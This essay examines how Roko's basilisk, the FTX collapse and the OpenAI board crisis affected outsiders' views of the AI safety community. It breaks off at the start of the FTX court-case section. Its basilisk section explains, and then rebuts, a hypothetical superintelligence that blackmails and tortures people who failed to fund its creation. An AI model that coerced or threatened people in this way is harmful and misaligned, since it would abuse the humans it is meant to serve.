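# Episodes that damaged the AI safety community's reputation with outsiders: Roko's basilisk, the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis

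## Who the AI safety community is and how damage to its reputation can be shown

The AI safety community is a network of researchers, funders, online forums and advocacy groups whose main concern is that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, human extinction included. It grew out of mailing lists and blogs around the year 2000. Its members now work at the leading AI companies, advise governments and hand out hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. Members and critics alike often say that three episodes hurt its standing with outsiders, meaning everyone who does not belong to it:

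- July 2010: Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI, which a user posted on the forum LessWrong and which later drew wide ridicule.
- November 2022: the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was paying for AI safety work and turned out to be running a fraud.
- November 2023: the OpenAI board crisis, in which the directors of the company behind ChatGPT dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days.

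Testing that claim requires deciding whose reputation it concerns, because several groups with different names share people, ideas and money.

### The groups and how they came together

The oldest strand begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher. As a teenager in the mid-1990s, he joined the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists new to the subject, the list also included Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky at first wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible, but by 2001 he was trying to work out how to make it benevolent. He never found an answer that satisfied him. The Singularity Institute, which he founded in 2000, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute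 (MIRI).

In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, cognitive bias and AI. The people who gathered around it and his essays make up the rationalist community. For years LessWrong was one of the few places where anyone discussed human-level AI as a practical prospect, and some future leaders of the AI industry read it. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly ran a LessWrong reading group at an earlier job.

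Effective altruism (EA) has a separate origin, in Oxford. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they judge most effective. The movement uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and its early causes included malaria prevention and the treatment of farm animals. Many of its leading thinkers then adopted longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a key moral priority. Extinction would prevent all of those future lives, so a longtermist can place a very high value on even a small reduction in its probability. According to Justen, by 2019 EA's leading figures regarded rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the coming century. The malaria work continued, and many effective altruists have never worked on AI.

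The money came largely through a grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a harsh critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, but in 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official focus. Justen puts its grants to the cause since then at more than $530 million. That is roughly an eighth of the more than $4 billion that Coefficient Giving (2025) reports having directed since 2014, but it was a large sum for a field as small as AI safety. EA dominates the AI safety ecosystem but is a minor presence in global health and animal welfare, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's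 insularity*. (Coefficient Giving funds Transformer and also Justen's employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Both disclose it.) For part of 2022 the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant programme, was a second large source.

Many adherents went to work at the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, attribute this to a belief that AI could greatly advance humanity or destroy it, depending on whether somebody finds a way to keep it obedient to human values. The links also extend to funding. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment within weeks. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a grant that Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new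 AI bogeyman*, cites as a typical tie.

Anthropic has the closest ties of the three. Seven senior OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders on safety. Moskovitz was a major early investor, and the head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Karnofsky, the husband of co-founder Daniela Amodei, joined the company in January 2025. But Scribner points out that neither Daniela nor her brother Dario, the chief executive, has ever identified as an effective altruist.

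### Why a scandal in one group can reach the others

Membership figures suggest that effective altruists and rationalists are distinct groups with a substantial overlap. *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, a post on the EA Forum by a long-standing member of both scenes, reports that a quarter of respondents to the 2024 LessWrong survey identify as effective altruists, and that 7% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey first heard of EA through LessWrong. That 7% is more than the share who first heard of it through GiveWell and Giving What We Can combined. Most people who identify with one group do not identify with the other. The two scenes have little contact in some cities but mix freely in the San Francisco Bay Area.

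They also argue with each other, often about Anthropic. People close to Yudkowsky tend to think it is hypocritical for the company to build the technology it warns about, while people close to Open Philanthropy tend to see it as a careful company that might set a standard for the rest. A critic who accuses "AI safety people" both of wanting to halt AI and of racing to build it is usually describing two different groups.

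Outsiders can see little of this, but they can see the same few donors, the same forum and the same neighbourhoods. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in a handful of buildings, share offices and date each other. As an example of the professional ties, it cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Several of METR's researchers came from the AI companies it evaluates, and it hired others from EA-linked funding and recruiting organisations.

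Some scholars also treat the groups around AI safety as one. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and a shared way of producing knowledge, held together by its forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism (EA) and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL and trace them to the eugenics tradition. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on that genealogy in its criticism of AI safety's attitude to race. The argument that the communities have merged is stronger than the one about ancestry because it concerns institutions and grants that anyone can look up. Shared ancestry is a poor guide to what a given researcher believes now, and the field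 has changed. Well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined the cause in 2023 without having come up through LessWrong or EA, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how the research has widened to include governance and system safety, partly in response to critics. Treating the groups as one was therefore more accurate in 2022 than it is in 2026, but officials still do it. When the US Defense Department attacked calls for slower AI development in September 2026, it named effective altruism as the enemy.

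Research on other scandals gives some reason to expect blame to spread this way. Greve's *On the loss of legitimacy and contagion of scandals* describes his study with Stefan Jonsson and Takako Fujiwara-Greve of Skandia, a respected Swedish financial group whose managers were disgraced from 2002 onwards. Customers also pulled money out of other firms, and the more a firm resembled Skandia in its organisation or line of business, the more it lost. Withdrawals peaked when press coverage did. The funds that lost customers had done nothing wrong, and the researchers found no sign that they earned lower returns. Some firms unlike Skandia gained, as money moved to independent funds and to funds under foreign insurers. If the pattern carries over, the FTX collapse should have hurt the organisations that most resembled Bankman-Fried's circle and might have helped those that clearly did not.

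Hornsey, Chapman, Mangan and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in all, reported in *The Moral Disillusionment Model of Organizational Transgressions*. They told people that an organisation had committed fraud, exploited women or mistreated workers, and varied only whether it was a company or a non-profit. Trust fell further for the non-profit because people had expected better of it, so its good name did not protect it. The same may be true of a movement that advertises its ethics, but the comparison is loose. FTX was a company, and the experiments dealt with an organisation's own misconduct, whereas EA's problem was the misconduct of a prominent supporter.

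### What counts as damage, and with whom

Reputational damage here means a lower opinion or less trust in some audience, caused by an episode, compared with what that audience would otherwise have thought. The last clause does most of the work. Let *A* be the audience's actual opinion at some date after the episode, and *W* the opinion it would have held on that date without the episode. Then

damage = *W* − *A*.

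Nobody can observe *W*, what opinion would have been without the episode. The usual substitute is *B*, opinion before the episode. Subtracting *A*, opinion afterwards, gives an estimate of the damage, *B* − *A*, that is wrong by exactly *B* − *W*. Suppose 40% of students thought well of the community before a scandal and 40% still did a year later, but growing interest in AI would otherwise have raised the figure to 50%. The scandal did ten points of damage, but polls would show no fall. If opinion was already falling for unrelated reasons, a before-and-after comparison overstates the damage by attributing the whole decline to the scandal.

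Some academics distrust the AI safety community for reasons unrelated to these episodes. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought of the community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the feeling to suspicion of someone trying to recruit you to a religion. They and other academics complain of insularity, overconfident posts on LessWrong and a habit of bypassing peer review. Distrust on those grounds is not evidence that FTX harmed the community's reputation.

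Opinion also has to belong to somebody. Outsiders fall into several audiences, and a scandal can pass one by while it absorbs another:

- the general public, most of whom know none of these groups by name;
- students, from whom the community recruits;
- journalists, who decide which label to attach to whom;
- the technology industry, together with the university researchers who train its staff;
- officials and politicians, who can adopt the community's proposals or campaign against them.

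The damage among the public is limited because people cannot think less of a movement they have never heard of. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, estimated in *Pulse 2024* that 12% of American adults would say they had heard of effective altruism, but only 1 to 2% could describe it even roughly correctly. The potential damage is presumably much greater among officials and technology executives.

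An audience's opinions of effective altruism (EA), the AI safety community and AI itself can also change independently. Someone may despise effective altruists and still share their fear of AI. While the administration was denouncing EA in September 2026, Nolan and Forlini cited a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans believed that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

### The kinds of evidence

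Forum posts, court filings and company statements establish what happened in each episode and who had ties to whom, but they do not measure what outsiders thought of it. Surveys can measure this for a defined audience on a given date. On their own, they cannot separate the effect of one event from that of everything else that happened between two surveys, and a survey first run after an episode has no earlier result for comparison.

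Records of behaviour, such as donations, sign-ups and appointments, show what people did when it required a sacrifice, but not why they did it. A donor may stop giving out of disgust, or because he lost his money in the same cryptocurrency crash. Later articles and speeches show that people remember an episode and find it useful in argument. They don't show whether the argument persuaded anyone, and a politician who already opposed AI regulation might well have made the same case with a different example. Organisations' own documents show what their leaders believed about the damage and what they did about it, though those leaders could misjudge outsiders' views and had a stake in how the documents presented events.

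### The ChatGPT timing problem

The most serious difficulty in showing damage is that the events happened so close together. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the board crisis came within a year of that release. Any comparison of opinion before and after FTX's collapse therefore also spans the release of ChatGPT.

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Coverage rose tenfold, and the articles linked AI more closely to danger and quoted experts and political leaders more often. The articles were gathered through Google Search, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be somewhat smaller. The researchers do not claim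 to have proved that ChatGPT caused the change in language. Nearly all the coverage that followed FTX's collapse also falls in their "after ChatGPT" period, so counting articles cannot separate the effects of the two events.

Polls show the same break. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who chose concern was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, by which time FTX had failed and ChatGPT was out. It was 52% in the next survey, which ran from 31 July to 6 August 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. So neither event moved the figure within weeks, but it rose 14 points over the following eight months. Fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange is an unlikely cause of that rise. The board crisis, which fell between the readings of 52% in 2023 and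 51% in 2024, had no visible effect. These polls don't measure what people think of the AI safety community, but they show how fast attitudes to AI were changing in the months when one would look for the effect of FTX.

It is also unclear in which direction ChatGPT's release distorts the comparison. Justen describes two consequences of that release and of GPT-4's a few months later. The movement grew and won over eminent scientists, which would raise *W* and so hide damage from FTX. A backlash also began, from researchers who thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms and from technologists who wanted AI to develop faster. That would lower *W*, and a careless observer would attribute the resulting hostility to Bankman-Fried.

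ChatGPT's release confuses some measures less than others. It gave people little reason to change their minds about pledging a tenth of their income to malaria charities, so a fall in such pledges after November 2022 would point more clearly to FTX than a change in attitudes to AI risk would. A survey can also ask people directly whether FTX changed their view, though this relies on them knowing. The basilisk post raises a different problem. It appeared on LessWrong in 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT, but Pew's series starts in 2021, far too late to supply a *B*.

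## Roko's basilisk: the post, its deletion and the ridicule

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong member writing under the name Roko published a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". According to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki that has long mocked LessWrong, he was then a respected and prolific contributor and an intern at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. A day earlier he had written about the guilt of people who feel they should give everything they have to prevent human extinction. The new post suggested that a future AI might punish those who had understood the danger and had not given enough.

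A commenter compared the idea to a "basilisk", an image in David Langford's 1988 story *BLIT* that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. The comparison fitted because, if Roko was right, reading his post put the reader in danger.

### The argument

The post was dense and relied on ideas that LessWrong members had discussed for years, without explaining them. The version of the argument below includes those ideas.

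1. People will one day build a superintelligent AI that controls the future and acts on humanity's behalf. Roko had in mind a goal that Yudkowsky had proposed for such an AI, "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV): roughly, what human beings would want if they knew more and had thought longer.
2. This AI would want to have existed sooner. More than 150,000 people die every day, and until it arrives humanity could go extinct.
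3. Donations to the cause make its arrival more likely, and people alive now can reason about how it will behave.
4. The AI therefore has a motive to be the kind of agent that punishes anyone who knew about the risk of extinction and gave less than all of their disposable income. People who foresee this will give more.
5. The threat can influence only those who have thought of it, so the ignorant are safe and the informed are not.
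6. Death is no escape. The AI could simulate a dead person in detail, and many on LessWrong held that a good enough copy of you is you.

Step 4 looks like a mistake, since nothing an AI does later can change what somebody gave in 2010. Roko's answer came from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The LessWrong wiki article *Roko's basilisk* explains the idea with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, recommends defecting, because that pays $5 more against a cooperator and $1 more against a defector. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, the copy will make the same choice you do, even though your choice doesn't cause it. The only possible results are then $10 each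 and $1 each, so you do better to cooperate.

Yudkowsky had sketched an alternative, timeless decision theory, whose followers take such connections into account even across long stretches of time. Roko noticed that a blackmailer might exploit the same connections. In the wiki's example, Alice lives now and Bob is a program that will run after her time. Bob is coded to do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she didn't. If Alice knows that code exactly and is certain that Bob will one day run, his threat works on her before he exists. If Bob instead followed causal decision theory, Alice could see from his code that he would never bother to reward or punish her, because doing so couldn't change whether she had left the money.

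Roko was arguing against building this kind of AI, which most retellings leave out. When a commenter objected that such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute's gates, he replied that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted the institute to replace CEV with a goal that could not use "negative incentives" on people working to reduce the risk of extinction. Rob Bensinger recovered this exchange in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). The post also offered worried donors a way to protect themselves, the "quantum billionaire trick" of the title. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky favours, anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch of reality. A donor who firmly resolved to give away the winnings would therefore have kept the bargain for the price of a ticket.

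### Why the threat fails

A little algebra shows what the threat would need in order to work. Let *b* be the value to the AI of one person's full donation, and *c* the cost of punishing one person who withheld it. Let *p* be the probability that the person donates if the AI is the punishing kind, and *q* the probability if it is not. A policy of punishing is worth having only if

*b*(*p* − *q*) > *c*(1 − *p*).

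The left side is what the threat brings in. The right side is the expected cost of carrying it out.

LessWrong commenters objected at once that an AI which already exists gains nothing by torturing people over past decisions, since the torture would use resources and bring in no donation. Someone who accepts timeless decision theory can reply that the AI's policy matters, not the single act. But a policy of punishment makes people more likely to donate only if they can tell an AI that would really punish them from one that is bluffing. Bluffing takes fewer resources, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2014 discussion that the LessWrong wiki reproduces, so a blackmailer would prefer to bluff. To rule that out, the victim would need detailed knowledge of a mind that nobody has built. Yudkowsky thought that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even on purpose.

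A person can also refuse to ever give in to threats. They are then no more likely to donate to a punishing AI than to a harmless one, so *p* equals *q*, the left side is zero, and an AI that can predict them has no reason to threaten them. Yudkowsky made this point in his first angry reply to Roko, arguing that people should accept deals that benefit both sides and ignore all blackmail.

The threat is weaker still because other possible AIs could make the opposite demand. For every AI that would punish people for giving too little, one can imagine another that would punish them for giving anything. There is no reason to think either demand more likely, so the two threats cancel out. Philosophers make the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. They point out that there are many possible gods, who want different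 things. Yudkowsky raised this objection in the original discussion, and Roko accepted the comparison with Pascal in 2020, according to RationalWiki.

The argument also requires a benevolent AI to torture people. Yudkowsky put the probability of that at about zero and added that if he expected a design to do so, he would build a different AI, which is close to what Roko had recommended.

None of this is a formal proof. Yudkowsky had not finished timeless decision theory, and the LessWrong wiki acknowledges that nobody has shown rigorously which theories of its type resist blackmail. A few people still consider the question open. *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post, goes through the counterarguments again for readers who fear they are already "ensnared", and warns that it may distress them. But the practical case against the basilisk does not depend on a proof, because Alice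 has nothing to respond to without precise knowledge of the AI's reasoning.

### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments began, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He told Roko in capital letters not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because enough detail would give them a motive. He said he was banning the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a reason to carry out their threats. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to dwell on the matter knew enough to be in danger, but he also told puzzled readers that Roko had potentially increased an AI's motive to do "extremely evil things".

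Within four hours he had deleted the post and the whole discussion. He wrote in his notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would be reason enough to delete it even if everything in it was false, as he hoped it was.

Yudkowsky explained himself more fully on Reddit years later. He wrote that he had been shocked because Roko thought he had found an idea that would get people tortured for knowing it, and had promptly posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky had considered Roko's version obviously wrong, but he worried that somebody might repair it. Since no reader could gain anything from the idea, he saw no reason to keep the post up. He called his outburst foolish and the removal "a huge mistake".

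Yudkowsky's doubts in 2010 about whether anyone knew enough to be at risk support this account. But his 2010 comment did not plainly say that Roko was wrong, which he later admitted was a failure. It also described a danger beyond bad dreams, so outsiders did not misread the comment when they took it as a sign of alarm.

The ban on discussion lasted until October 2015. Moderators periodically removed comments on the subject, leaving pages full of "comment deleted". According to RationalWiki, most of the removed comments argued against the basilisk, so frightened readers lost the material most likely to calm them. Roko deleted everything he had written on the site, then came back briefly to say he wished he had never come across any of these ideas.

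The earliest recorded loss of goodwill came that September, when a LessWrong user called waitingforgodel wrote that they were unsure whether to keep helping the Singularity Institute. The user said its people had turned from "nerdy-but-fun" into "scary-cult-like-weirdos", and gave Yudkowsky's reaction and Roko's removal as the reasons, not the argument itself. In December the same user threatened that each time a moderator censored a post, they would send emails meant to encourage harmful regulation and so raise the risk of human extinction very slightly. This is the testimony of one angry person, but it connects a lower opinion to a stated cause, which very little of the later evidence does.

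### How the story spread

While LessWrong stayed silent about the post, others told the story. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's page on LessWrong about an idea so horrible that the site's leaders had to suppress it. "Yes they really do believe that," the editor wrote, inferring it from Yudkowsky's comments. LessWrong users called it "the Forbidden Post". One of them first used the name "Roko's basilisk" in February 2011, but Google searches for it rose sharply only in late 2012, more than two years after the deletion.

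RationalWiki then gave the subject its own article. Its editors say they wrote it because distressed LessWrong readers were emailing them for help they could not get on LessWrong. The article was the main source on the affair for several years. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers and former readers, 323 people said they had read the argument in Roko's post and 314 said they had read it on RationalWiki. Scholars had to rely on RationalWiki too. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an article that treats such thought experiments as a kind of implicit religion, cites RationalWiki's copy of the deleted post in its bibliography.

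The press was slow to cover the basilisk. In July 2012 the New York technology site Betabeat reported that rationalists still avoided talking about it aloud. On 15 June 2014 a thread on the community site MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), brought RationalWiki's account to new readers, with the joke that they were now in danger too. On 17 July the online magazine *Slate* ran David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". A participant in *Another LessWrongers are crazy article*, LessWrong's thread about the piece, described it as *Slate*'s most-read recent article.

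Auerbach was more careful than many who wrote about the basilisk later. He wrote that Yudkowsky censored it because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he expected such an AI to exist. But he also wrote that at least some LessWrong members, he didn't say how many, held all the beliefs that would make the basilisk a threat to them. He quoted a friend's remark that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism".

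In November 2014 the webcomic xkcd brought the story to a much larger audience with a strip about an AI in a box. By then the joke was more about the people than the idea. In the strip's hover text, as recorded in explain xkcd's *1450*, the speaker is building an AI to torment everyone who failed to mock "the Roko's Basilisk people".

Yudkowsky's attempts to correct the record made matters worse. He posted twelve paragraphs attacking RationalWiki in Reddit's xkcd forum, where nobody had mentioned the site. The forum's moderators removed them for breaking the rule on being nice and later restored an edited version. In LessWrong's thread about the strip, *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a member complained that Yudkowsky had expelled several people from a LessWrong Facebook group without warning after they discussed the *Slate* article. Yudkowsky replied that he had been clearing out stupid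 comments in general and that mockery of the basilisk was a legitimate target. Others urged him to answer with an amused apology, and one proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute.

In 2018 the basilisk became celebrity news. The musician Grimes had put a character called Roccoco Basilisk in a 2015 video, and The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes the idea as sparking her relationship with Musk. In April 2018 a character in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* cited the basilisk as his reason for agreeing to work on an AI project. The argument changed as it reached a larger audience. In The Conversation's version, Roko asks whether we should help an all-powerful AI into existence or risk eternal punishment. The article omits his proposal to change the AI's goals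 and the exemption for people who knew nothing of the matter.

By 2020 the story had become a stock joke. The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), by an outside critic of the rationalists, calls it "basically a meme used to mock LW, or tech geeks more broadly" but says it is unclear how seriously anyone took it. Later writers still emphasized the ban. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* quotes Roko's central paragraph accurately, under a headline about a "banned thought experiment you might regret reading about". After Yudkowsky co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, a hostile blogger cited the basilisk as an example of the thinking behind the book.

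Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (9 September 2026) opens with Roko's basilisk. By then, "cult" and "doomer" were already common terms of abuse for people worried about AI. The essay says the basilisk is popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists", whom it calls the most exhausting humans who ever lived. The original quarrel took place on one forum sixteen years earlier, but the essay associates the basilisk with several movements, including one that had no part in the quarrel.

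### Belief, distress and money

LessWrong's defenders reply that almost nobody there accepted the argument. Bensinger points out that anyone with a few points of "karma", the site's measure of standing, could publish a post, and that other users promptly rejected this one. RationalWiki's article is inconsistent, reporting in one place that commenters found the reasoning so compelling that they now expected worse punishment, and in another that the same comments contained extensive refutations.

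The best figures come from the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. The survey ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and had 3,083 respondents, about half of whom answered most of the questions on the basilisk. Asked whether Roko's argument was correct, 75 people (5.1%) said yes. Eight of those had said they didn't know what the thought experiment was, and most surveys attract a few per cent of absurd answers. Another 23.1% called the argument correct but thought that, for other reasons, its conclusions did not apply, and 71.8% said no. Very few people believed in the threat, though more than a quarter saw some merit in the reasoning. The respondents chose to take part and answered almost six years after the post, so the figures are only a rough guide to opinion in 2010. Michael Anissimov, once the institute's advocacy director, did take the idea seriously, and in 2013 he called people foolish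 for dismissing it.

The distress was real, but later accounts exaggerated it. Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute had suffered terrible nightmares about the possibility, evidently before he published anything. RationalWiki's editors received an unstated number of worried emails. By 2021 LessWrong members were discussing a Wikipedia passage about "nervous breakdowns". In the 2016 survey, 8.8% reported having felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and another 11.8% said they had, but only because they worried about everything. Of those who said how long they had worried, 88% said their longest spell lasted an hour or less, while 13 people reported a month or more. The distress may have been serious for those 13, and the ban had made help harder to find.

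There is no good evidence that anyone gave money out of fear. RationalWiki described the basilisk as an argument used to win donations, and news sites repeated this, but Bensinger found no example of anyone using it that way. Roko had drawn the opposite conclusion. The survey did find that people who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI. They gave $6,601, about 5% of the total, which matches their share of the respondents. People who can worry about a vengeful AI probably worry about AI in general, which would explain their donations without any blackmail. The survey's author, who had looked for signs that MIRI profited from the fear, invited anyone who still made the accusation to produce evidence.

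Critics have a better argument that these corrections don't answer. RationalWiki acknowledges that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky endorsed the basilisk, but says they endorsed nearly all of its premises: that copies of you are you, that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes deserve serious weight, and that agents can bargain across time. Auerbach was less troubled by the basilisk than by people who think they have risen above ordinary morality. On this view, it matters little how many people believed in the basilisk, because the founder of a site about clear thinking had responded to a bad argument with insults and secrecy.

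Some LessWrong members agreed with part of this criticism. One wrote in the 2014 thread on the *Slate* article that LessWrong was unusual more for being so accommodating to people who worried about the basilisk than for worrying about it. The charge of poor judgement is fair, and Yudkowsky has conceded much of it. The charge about the premises is weaker, because decision theorists outside LessWrong also study how agents who predict one another should act, and LessWrong users used much the same premises to reject Roko's conclusion.

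No survey appears to have asked the public, journalists or computer scientists about LessWrong before and after the story spread, so it is unclear whether the episode lowered outsiders' opinion of AI safety. Some members thought it hurt them. In the 2016 survey, 253 people, about one in six of those who answered, said that thought experiments of this kind were dangerous because they made everybody involved look foolish. The LessWrong wiki suggests that the basilisk may have driven away conventional computer scientists while attracting people who like strange ideas. One participant in the thread on the *Slate* article welcomed it as good publicity, arguing that most readers would soon forget it and that the curious ones were the people LessWrong wanted.

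## The FTX collapse and its ties to AI safety funding

The collapse of FTX cost its customers about $8 billion, whereas Roko's basilisk embarrassed one forum and cost outsiders nothing. Sam Bankman-Fried, who was responsible for the collapse, was one of the largest funders of AI safety for most of 2022. Critics who hold the fraud against the AI safety community point to ideas he shared with it, people who worked with him or vouched for him, and money he gave or invested. They often don't distinguish between these connections. Most of the ideas and people were part of effective altruism before they had anything to do with AI, and the largest sum of money was an investment in an AI company, not a donation.

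### How effective altruists gave Bankman-Fried his start

Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and already a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by how much well-being they produce overall, when he met MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. MacAskill convinced him that he could do the most good by taking a highly paid job in finance and giving the money away, an approach effective altruists call "earning to give". TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, a March 2023 investigation, dates their meeting to 2013, while Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, dates it to 2012.

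Bankman-Fried worked at the trading firm Jane Street and later at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which MacAskill had co-founded. In autumn 2017 he launched the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been CEA's chief executive. They planned to give half the profits to EA causes. Naia Bouscal, an early software engineer there, told TIME that almost everyone who joined in the first months was an effective altruist and had come for that reason.

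Alameda's starting capital also came from effective altruists, years before Bankman-Fried financed their movement. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. People who spoke to TIME said Alameda would have needed months to raise a similar amount elsewhere, and would never have got such good terms. Tallinn is himself a link to AI safety, as a donor who has put millions into EA-linked non-profits and AI start-ups.

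Bankman-Fried started FTX in the spring of 2019. Investors eventually valued it at $32 billion, according to Bitcoin Magazine, and it became the second-largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world. FTX borrowed EA's language in its advertising. One advertisement showed Bankman-Fried's face beside a line about wanting to make "the biggest global impact for good".

MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried in public and in private. In a 2022 podcast he called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam". When Elon Musk was buying Twitter that year, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill replied "Very much so!", adding that Bankman-Fried was dedicated to the long-term future of humanity. In August MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, his book on longtermism, and celebrated at a New York restaurant with a $438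 tasting menu. In the invitation, he named the host as "my friend, Sam Bankman-Fried".

### The Future Fund's grants

Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to support ambitious projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million by the end of the year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to an early version of the EA Forum's wiki entry *Future Fund*. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher and prominent figure in EA, ran it, working with MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Aschenbrenner later went to OpenAI and Balwit to Anthropic.

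Accounts of how much the FTX Future Fund gave differ. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* reports $132 million in 262 grants during the first four months. The finished version of the EA Forum entry says around $100 million, and TIME says more than $160 million in under nine months. Part of the gap probably comes from the dates covered and whether the count includes grants promised but not yet paid. On any of these figures, the fund reached the bottom of its planned range but fell far short of the top.

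About $32 million of the $132 million (24%) went to AI safety research, making it a major beneficiary but not the main one. Roughly $33 million went to three organisations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors; $13.9 million to CEA; and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford.

Even so, for one spring FTX's new fund apparently spent faster than the average pace of Open Philanthropy, the field's main donor. The fund's $32 million in four months comes to about $8 million a month, while Open Philanthropy's $530 million since 2016 comes to about $5 million a month.

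The way the Future Fund gave out money also increased the number of people tied to it. In a June 2022 update, Future Fund (2022) described a system of "regranting", in which it gave budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to people outside its staff. These people recommended grants to projects they knew about, and the fund approved the recommendations by default. A researcher could therefore receive FTX money through an acquaintance without ever dealing with Bankman-Fried. The fund also ran an open call for applications.

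### The stake in Anthropic

FTX's investment in Anthropic was more than fifteen times as large as those AI safety grants. In April 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022), the start-up announced its second major funding round. Bankman-Fried led the round, and the other investors included Tallinn, Caroline Ellison, who became Alameda's chief executive, and Nishad Singh, a senior FTX engineer. FTX put in $500 million, at a time when Anthropic was worth $3.4 billion, as reported in Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). (A summary by ABI, an American association of bankruptcy professionals, dates the investment to 2021.)

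The $500 million bought shares in Anthropic, and whether it counts as AI safety funding depends on one's side in the community's dispute over the company. Anthropic described itself as "an AI safety and research company" and said the money would help it build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying and improving the safety of AI models that need a lot of computing power. Its critics in the community would say that FTX paid for work that made AI less safe, so adding the $500 million to the $32 million and calling the total "AI safety funding" is misleading.

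### The run on the exchange and the court cases

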